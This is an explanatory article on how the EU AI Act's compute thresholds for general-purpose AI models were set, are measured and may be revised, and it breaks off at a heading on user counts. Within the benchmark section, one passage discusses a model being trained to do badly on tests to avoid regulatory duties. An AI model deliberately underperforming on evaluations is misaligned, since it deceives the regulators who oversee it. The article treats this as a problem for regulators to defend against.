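# How the EU sets and revises the thresholds that decide which AI Act duties apply to foundation models

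## What do the AI Act's thresholds for foundation models decide?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages up to August 2028. Most of the Act covers AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the large models that companies use to build those products. A company that puts such a model on the EU market is its "provider" and has basic duties, mostly documentation. Providers of the most capable models have heavier duties, aimed at dangers to society as a whole.

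A foundation model provider's duties under the AI Act depend largely on how much computation went into training the model. The basic duties in Chapter V apply above a first threshold, and heavier ones normally apply too above a second, which is a hundred times higher. Providers of models below the first threshold usually have no duties under that chapter. A third threshold determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own.

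### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The two bodies that pass EU laws, the Parliament and the Council of member-state governments, added the chapter on foundation models later, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 used the researchers' term "foundation model", but the final law uses "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model). Reuters still used the older term in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) for the models of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral.

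Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model mainly by its breadth. The model must display "significant generality", be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many different products. The definition applies whether the provider sells access over the internet or offers the model as a free download. It excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and have not been released. It also excludes a chess program, however much computing power its makers used, because the program does only one thing.

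### How much computation is 10^25 FLOP?

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as a multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations this takes, not the number performed per second.

For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a small model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

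These amounts of computation are easier to picture as time on chips. Another of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 processors, an older data-centre chip. If each chip ran at half its peak speed, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 of the same chips would need about 18 hours to reach 10^23 FLOP, 11 weeks to reach 10^25, and a little over two years to reach 10^26. Newer chips shorten all three times by the same proportion.

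When the guidelines came out in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

### Two classes of model, two sets of duties

The upper class is the "GPAI model with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact ..." of GPAI models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through the products built on them. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, so a model that is among the most advanced one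 year may not be two years later. The European Commission expects the standard to rise as capabilities do.

| | GPAI model | GPAI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way in | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Duties | Article 53: keep technical documentation for the authorities; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Everything in Article 53, plus Article 55: evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
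| Notice to the Commission | None | Within two weeks (Article 52) |
| Effect of a free, open-source release | Removes the first two duties | Removes none |

The last row is important to companies that publish their models for anyone to use. Below 10^25 FLOP, a provider with a genuinely free and open licence is exempt from the two documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from the Article 54 duty to appoint a representative in the EU. Above that threshold, these exemptions end and the duties in Article 55 also apply.

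The heavier duties also start early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing budgets well before training begins, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The Commission treats the model's "lifecycle" as beginning with that run and continuing through every later update by the same provider. The provider must assess risks throughout that period, not only at launch.

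### Three numbers and who set them

The only threshold the legislature itself set is 10^25 FLOP, in Article 51(2). A model whose cumulative training compute exceeds it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore to carry systemic risk, unless the provider shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate individual models as carrying systemic risk, whatever their training compute.

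The Commission chose the other two numbers in its guidelines of July 2025. The Act sets no figure for what makes a model "general-purpose", though one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission used that figure to set a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and added that the model must be able to generate text or speech, or to produce images or video from text.

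The criterion for identifying a GPAI model, based on training compute and type of output, is only "indicative", and the European Commission lists exceptions. A language model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 FLOP is very likely a GPAI model. A model trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech also meets the criterion, since it produces text, but it is not a GPAI model because it can do nothing else. An unusually versatile model that does not meet the criterion can still be a GPAI model.

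The last threshold decides when a company that trains an existing model further becomes a provider itself. The Act leaves this open, but the Commission treats the company as a provider once the additional training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The company's duties under Article 53 then cover only the modification, such as the data it added. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities as well, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55.

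Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and another company modifies it using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a sixth of the original compute, below the threshold of one third, so the second company stays an ordinary customer. But developers often don't disclose their compute. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10^24, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. The same modification would then make the second company a provider with the full set of duties. The Commission says few modifications were that large in 2025 and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

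The thresholds differ in legal force. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is law, but the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and decides that it is not a GPAI model does not break any rule by disagreeing with the guidelines, but it takes a risk because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

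### Who can change them

The Commission can revise or withdraw its own guidelines, and has promised to review them as technology, the market and enforcement experience develop. The 10^25 threshold is set in law, and changing it would normally require the EU to pass another law. Article 51(3) provides a shorter route, under which the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Article's examples of such technical progress are better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

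A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under a power the legislature has given it, and which Parliament or the Council can block. In the provision on amending the thresholds, "shall" imposes a duty on the Commission, but "when necessary" leaves someone to judge when that duty arises, with no date or formula to settle it. The guidelines use softer language, in which the Commission "is empowered" to make the change.

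A delegated act that changed the presumption threshold in Article 51 would also affect some modified models. For modifiers who don't know how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission's guidelines use a substitute figure, which is a third of whatever the presumption threshold is at the time. If the threshold rose from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the substitute figure would also rise tenfold, to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, without any change to the guidelines.

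The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of the work behind any such decision. Its staff supervise GPAI providers, receive their notifications and prepare decisions about models, but the Commission itself adopts delegated acts and designates models. A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists provides outside expertise and can alert the AI Office to a particular model. The panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, which also announced that the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate had been appointed the AI Office's lead scientific adviser.

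### The position in December 2026

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could decide which models belonged in the upper class but could not punish anyone for ignoring the duties. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission describes these talks as its first tool of choice and intends to continue them.

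According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the percentage determines the maximum fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), which calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The questions depended on how a provider's models were classified, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra ones on Article 55, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways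 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked for themselves which class they are in.

Shortly before this, lawmakers amended the AI Act without changing the number. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended dozens of the Act's provisions. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and extended the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems, including many that developers build on their own models. It did not change Article 51 or the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July with the Omnibus included,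 still lists the threshold as 10^25.

The remaining option is for the Commission to use its own power under Article 51(3) to amend the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press reporting on an internal note, indicates that in February 2026 the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. The review may not lead to a new threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

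As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act under Article 51(3) or published a draft of one. Its internal work may be further along, since officials can prepare a draft for months before publishing it.

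## Why does the Act fix a number and also let the Commission change it?

Negotiators added the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the AI Act in December 2023, in the last days of negotiation. They wanted a test that would work as soon as the law applied, and no one had a reliable way to measure a model's capabilities directly. They also expected any threshold based on computation to go out of date. So they wrote a number into the law but let the Commission change it and apply the same classification to individual models below it.

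Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the text in "trilogues", closed meetings where they agree on a common version of a law. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and drafted the Council's compromises. Some of the main texts are public, but others came out only through leaks to journalists.

The table distinguishes delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block, from implementing acts. An implementing act specifies how to carry out a law, and the Commission needs the backing of a committee of member-state officials to adopt one.

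| Date in 2023 | Text | Compute threshold for stricter duties | How the threshold could change | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament's negotiating position | None | – | Official publication |
| 17 October | Spanish presidency's options paper | Yes, with the figure left open | Updates after consultation, using methods from implementing acts | Restricted paper, now on the Council's website |
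| November | French, German and Italian paper | None | – | Leak |
| 28 November | Spanish presidency's draft articles | 10^26 FLOP | Implementing act | Restricted paper, now on the Council's website |
| 7 December | Compromise text | 10^25 FLOP | Delegated act | Leak |

### Parliament's text had no threshold

The European Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A new Article 28b placed duties on every provider of a foundation model, whatever the model's size, including providers that released their models under free and open-source licences. Before release, a provider had to show how it had identified and reduced the model's foreseeable harm to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

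The Council had settled its own position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. It covered general-purpose AI only as finished systems, and only where companies might use them for high-risk purposes. It left the Commission to set the detailed requirements later, by implementing act. Kutterer (2024) writes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that this avoided a clash between member states whose views were diverging. So the two institutions already differed on how much to leave to the Commission before either had considered a compute threshold.

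### Spain proposed a class of "very capable" models

The idea of a threshold reached the formal talks on 17 October, when the Spanish presidency sent member states' ambassadors a paper of possible compromises (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Under its proposals, all foundation models would have basic transparency duties, and "very capable" ones would also need risk assessments and testing by outside experts. A third set of duties would cover widely used products built on foundation models.

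The presidency defined very capable models as those that surpass the state of the art and whose abilities experts may not yet fully understand. It acknowledged that there were no tools yet to predict or measure such capabilities, and proposed training compute as a stand-in. The law would presume that a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute was very capable. The provider would have to notify a new AI Office, but could try to rebut the presumption. In exceptional cases the Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable, for example after a warning from scientists.

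The paper gave no figure for the compute threshold. The presidency suggested only that it should match what people expected of the best models due in 2024 and 2025. For widely used products, the paper tentatively proposed thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users.

The Commission would settle much of the rest through implementing acts, which would contain benchmarks for deciding what counts as a foundation model, and tools and methods for predicting and measuring capabilities. Those tools would guide updates to the compute threshold, after consultation with experts and stakeholders. The presidency's main reason for allowing updates was that models were becoming more efficient, so the same compute would produce more capability each year. It also warned that the research behind the proxy was very recent and covered only language models.

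Some groups outside the negotiations wanted the law itself to settle even less. Google (2023) proposed that the law state only an objective and that voluntary codes define the evaluations that decide which models are in scope. RCG, in a position paper on the trilogues, asked for an independent AI Office that would issue the thresholds itself, starting with compute. The presidency preferred to house the Office in the Commission, mainly to save money and use existing expertise, and the final Act places it there.

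At first the tiered approach seemed likely to succeed. After the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, summarising a Euractiv report, says that Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, then drafted four criteria for "high-impact" models, with firm thresholds. Parliament's team had accepted that only some models would face the heavier duties, but it wanted the law to define clearly which ones.

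### Three governments opposed binding rules

The talks broke down on 10 November. France and Germany wanted the planned rules on foundation models withdrawn, arguing that the rules would hurt domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's representatives ended the meeting early. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* quotes a parliamentary adviser who left thinking the Act had at most a 10% chance of passing.

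Italy then joined France and Germany in a "non-paper", an unofficial document that governments use to test support for a position. Its contents are known from leaks. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that the three governments wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. TechInformed, quoting Reuters' account of the non-paper, reports that they opposed "un-tested norms" and argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". Under their proposal, developers would have to publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model.

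That argument left no role for a compute threshold, because training compute is the same whether a hospital or a games studio uses the model. The dispute was therefore about whether to regulate a class of models at all, and negotiators had to resolve that before the choice of number mattered.

The negotiators had little time, with the last scheduled trilogue on 6 December and European elections due the following year. At a conference in mid-November, Benifei suggested leaving some details out of the text for the AI Office to develop later. He was speaking about the Act's governance in general, but his suggestion shows that delegation also appealed to negotiators as a way to finish on time. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, reported that Parliament still wanted binding requirements, the Commission had proposed two tiers and the Council remained divided.

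### The number fell from 10^26 to 10^25

The presidency's draft articles of 28 November, in a second note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities at 10^26 FLOP. Under a separate presumption, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would count as having a significant effect on the market. Either presumption could put a model in the systemic-risk class.

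The draft already had most of the final Act's procedures for classifying models. Providers would notify the Commission within two weeks and could argue that their model was an exception. The Commission could designate further models, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the cost of training and performance on benchmarks. It could also update both thresholds in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", a phrase that remains in Article 51(3).

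Parliament and the Council still disagreed about the form of those updates. The presidency listed the compute threshold among six cases where Parliament wanted delegated acts and the Council wanted implementing acts. It planned to insist on implementing acts because they involve member states more in the decision. But it told the ambassadors that it would probably have to concede some of the six to Parliament, and asked them which ones they could give up.

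The final trilogue began on 6 December and took 37 hours of negotiation, according to Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. Negotiators settled the rules on models in the first part. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports that a compromise document seen by Euractiv automatically put models above 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class. Kutterer analyses a compromise text dated 7 December, which the news outlet Contexte leaked. That text had the same figure and let the Commission amend it by delegated act, so the Council had given way on that point. The number of business users had become one of the factors the Commission could weigh when designating a model.

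The threshold fell to a tenth of the presidency's figure in nine days. Negotiators had discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to Kutterer. The lowest of these is a hundredth of the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission, under its guidelines, now begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

Researchers had suggested the higher figure, 10^26, in July 2023 as a simple test for potentially dangerous models. The US executive order on AI had also used it as its reporting threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* points out.

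At a press briefing on 11 December, the Commission said the lower figure was meant to capture the frontier models of the day, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. But the Commission also told reporters that lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would apply to particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because setting a threshold to capture current models requires a rough idea of how much compute they used.

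The change fits a shift in which models the threshold was meant to cover. In October the presidency wanted a figure that matched the models of 2024 and 2025, but by December the Commission was describing one that matched existing models. Hacker (2023), a law professor, wrote on 9 December that only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and considered the threshold too high. A threshold of 10^26 might have covered no models at first. Since 2025, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold.

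### Three ways to write the rule

A number written into the Act can apply from the first day, before a regulator has developed any tests. The presidency relied on this in October when it proposed compute as a trigger to use when the Act entered into force. Parliament's negotiators also leaned towards firm thresholds. But in the negotiating papers that have become public, nobody argues for a compute figure that only new legislation could change. The presidency expected efficiency gains to undermine any such figure, and Kutterer likewise concluded that a FLOP threshold would "decay over time", since smaller models with better training data were already beating larger ones.

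Another design was to put criteria in the law and leave the number to a regulator. RCG's proposal for an independent office came closest to this. The October paper partly followed this design, describing the models it targeted but leaving the figure and the methods of measurement for later. The case for this design was that measurement was immature and experts could revise a number faster than lawmakers could. Google made a similar case for adaptable metrics, but wanted voluntary codes to supply them. The disadvantage was delay, because the AI Office did not yet exist and companies would not know who had the heavier duties until someone set a number.

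The negotiators put a number in Article 51(2) and gave the Commission the power to amend it in Article 51(3). The presidency explained that, under its November draft, thresholds would classify models "initially" and the Commission would keep the benchmarks up to date with the market and the technology. The Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and it matched the best models available, the Commission could put that model in the upper class without changing the threshold.

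This arrangement also gave each side part of what it wanted, which may help explain why it survived the final night. Parliament got binding duties, a number in the law and a say over later changes. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but the heavier duties fell on very few companies, and those companies could use codes of practice to show that they complied. The negotiating papers barely touch on the separate question of how much discretion a regulator should have over such a number.

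The November draft only "empowered" the Commission to update the thresholds, whereas the adopted Act gives it less freedom by requiring it to do so "when necessary". None of the public negotiating papers explains the change.

### Recital 111 calls the number an "initial threshold"

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act gives the fullest official explanation of the compromise. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. This one describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force. According to the recital, lawmakers should therefore set "an initial threshold", and a model that meets it is presumed to pose systemic risk.

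According to the recital, the threshold "should be adjusted over time to reflect technological and industrial changes" and supplemented with benchmarks and indicators of capability. Article 51(3) is slightly narrower, mentioning only technological developments. The European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, that it could change the value, add further thresholds, or do both.

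Under the recital, any replacement thresholds and benchmarks should also be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them. They may take into account how the provider will release the model and how many users it may affect, which partly restores the concern with reach in the presidency's drafts.

The AI Office should consult the scientific community, industry, civil society and other experts on these changes. The recital does not specify how often, or how much weight to give each group's views.

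## What should a threshold measure, and how is it measured?

Training compute is the most practical measure for deciding which models need close attention before release, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to measuring what the AI Act aims to control, but they can only be run on a finished model and go out of date quickly. User numbers show how far a model's faults could spread, not how capable it is.

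Much of the detailed work on these options comes from six studies by outside experts. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, published them in October 2025. The European Commission (2025) says the work informed the July 2025 guidelines, but the studies give their authors' views, not official policy.

| Measure | Does it track capability or risk? | When can a provider know it? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to a small firm |
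|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability, roughly; risk only indirectly | Shortly before training | Partly, from chips, energy use and cloud records | Low, and only well-funded firms come near 10^25 FLOP |
| Capability benchmarks | Capability, until most models do well on them | After training | Yes, if they can use the model | Perhaps $1,000 and three days' work per test |
| Safety benchmarks | Some specific risks | After training | In principle, but agreed methods are scarce | High, unless only capable models take them |
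| Number of users | How widely harm could spread | After release | Hardly; only the companies hosting a model know | Low for firms that already count users |

### Why compute comes first

Most of a language model's training compute usually goes into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs were associated with better predictions. Training compute is some guide to a model's average performance across many tasks, but little guide to its performance on any one of them.

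The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can usually estimate total training compute with some confidence in the last two weeks before the main training run, when there is no model to benchmark yet.

Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, so regulators need one threshold instead of two. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives this as a reason for using compute. It also calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it will keep looking for other criteria that small companies could apply easily.

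### Two ways to count the operations

The simpler method is the rule of thumb for language models given earlier, except that it counts only active parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula multiplies by six because training on one token takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

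A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25. It includes the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows as texts get longer. The difference is only about 6%, because most of the training texts were around 8,000 tokens long and only about 5% of the training used very long ones.

The word "active" matters because a "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold for systemic risk, while counting all of them would give 5.4 × 10^25, well above it.

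The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves, typically 20% to 60% for language models. Chips lose time waiting for data and for earlier steps to finish. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

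The hardware method captures everything that runs on the chips, whatever the training technique, but it cannot easily separate operations that count toward the threshold from those that do not. The design-based method can separate them, but only if the provider knows and discloses how each stage of training worked.

Across 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For a model near the threshold, the choice of method could therefore determine whether it exceeds the threshold, since one method might give 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would make providers report both figures and would compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold.

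The Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold of 10^25.

### Can anyone outside the company check?

The AI Office can ask a provider for both estimates and compare them. It can also calculate a third from the energy used in training. Erben and colleagues treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that something is wrong. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Neither check would reliably catch a company that invented a consistent set of figures.

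Cloud companies could provide better evidence, because they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand those records, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Some developers also own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, which makes the records less independent.

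Training runs that companies never report are even harder to find, so the threshold currently relies heavily on providers' honesty. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a map of large computing clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protecting employees who report violations.

### What "cumulative" compute includes

The 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, this includes compute used for activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces). Modern training involves many other activities, often with several models, and the recital does not specify how much of this counts.

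Under the annex to the Commission's guidelines, providers assessing a model against the 10^25 threshold should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, the count covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

| Activity | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's annex? |
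|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the company keeps private | Yes, including samples it throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose parameters go into the new model | Yes |
| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score the main model's answers | No |
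| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Testing the finished model, including for safety | No |

A company that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since other developers may be unable to tell such data from ordinary text on the internet. This gives a company near the threshold an incentive to publish its synthetic data, which could lower its total. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data altogether, though they acknowledge that the recital mentions it.

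In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total, although the general rule appears to cover the compute used to produce those outputs. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and pass on many of its abilities to a small one that stays below 10^25 FLOP.

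In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Making the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of roughly 500 to 1. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, but its general rule and its treatment of discarded data suggest that the compute used for the attempts counts toward the threshold.

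Suppose a company combines ten models, each trained separately with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The annex appears to require adding up their training compute, which gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the new model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, because the abilities of combined models rarely add up. They concede that a company could exploit their rule to hide compute.

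These choices affect how companies train models as well as what they report. A company close to the threshold has more reason to use activities that do not count towards it. The Commission says its list may change as technology evolves.

### Measuring capability with benchmarks

The Act's standard for the upper class is capability that matches or exceeds that of the most advanced models, so the most direct approach is to test for it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, in another of the JRC studies, combine several benchmark results into one score and compare it with that of a chosen reference model. Their method has five steps:

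1. Choose varied benchmarks. Their worked example uses MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
2. Run them on a wide range of models. The example has 33.
3. Put the results on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by a measure of its spread.
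4. Apply principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results that best captures the differences between models. The authors interpret this combination as general capability.
5. Calculate the same weighted score for a reference model. Any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

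| Benchmark | Weight on the raw result | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The last column adds up to 6.23. Subtracting a constant of 5.25 gives GPT-4o a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The combined score captured 69% of the variation between models. After the rescaling, the four benchmarks had almost equal weight, so a simple average would have ranked the models in much the same way. The paper includes such a version for regulators who want something easier to explain.

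In this example, capability and compute thresholds would classify some models differently. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, although its training compute was nearly four times the Act's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, although DeepSeek trained it on a cluster with only an eighth as many chips as Meta used for Llama.

However, the figures are too rough to settle individual cases. They include a score of 73% on the mathematics problems for Llama 2 7B, a small older model, and 45% for Llama 3.1 405B, which is hard to believe. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures.

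The paper leaves the choice of reference model to the regulator, since statistics cannot determine it. It uses GPT-4o as an arbitrary example to show how the method works. A weaker reference model would put more companies in the upper class and a stronger one fewer, just as lowering or raising a compute threshold would.

The paper proposes testing in stages to limit costs. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway, would need no more tests. Other models would take the science and mathematics tests, and only those that did well would go on to the expensive tests, which require completing software projects. As a rule of thumb, a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days.

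Cheating is a bigger problem with tests than with compute. A provider that wanted to avoid the heavier duties could train its model to do badly on the chosen tests, or run them carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect providers to be reluctant to do this because customers look at the same scores. They also propose exact testing instructions, and say that if the regulator gets a much better result with the same method, the regulator's result should be used.

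### Benchmarks stop working when most models do well

Once the best models all score close to 100%, a benchmark no longer shows which is more capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark "saturated" when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They propose replacing saturated benchmarks in a review every six months.

Their example soon became outdated. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, already scored 95% on the mathematics problems and 97% on the programming tasks. By July 2025 the authors considered GPT-4o too old to use as a reference and suggested OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead. By late 2026 leading models had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so the four in the example would probably show little difference between them.

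Replacing a benchmark also changes the scale. A score of 0.99 under the old formula is not comparable with a score under a formula that contains different tests, so the regulator would have to retest the reference model and many others and calculate new weights. A compute threshold works without this recalibration, although the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute keeps changing.

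### Adding tests for specific dangers

General capability is only a proxy for risk. A model with unremarkable scores in science and mathematics might be unusually likely to help with a cyberattack. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that would classify models by both their general capabilities and their results on safety benchmarks.

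All GPAI models would first undergo cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a minimum, and those intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more demanding tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The proposal does not settle whether a bad safety result could be enough by itself. Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks to find dangerous models that are not among the most capable, which suggests that it could. But the first round would excuse many of those models from the tests most likely to expose them. The second trigger would add little unless the minimum score were low, and a low minimum would raise costs for smaller companies.

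The tests are also immature. One survey that Vanschoren cites found 144 safety datasets, but many cover a single narrow problem, and many include questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity tests are fairly well developed, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a widely used set of safety tests, but there is no agreed failure rate at which a risk becomes systemic.

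### Counting users

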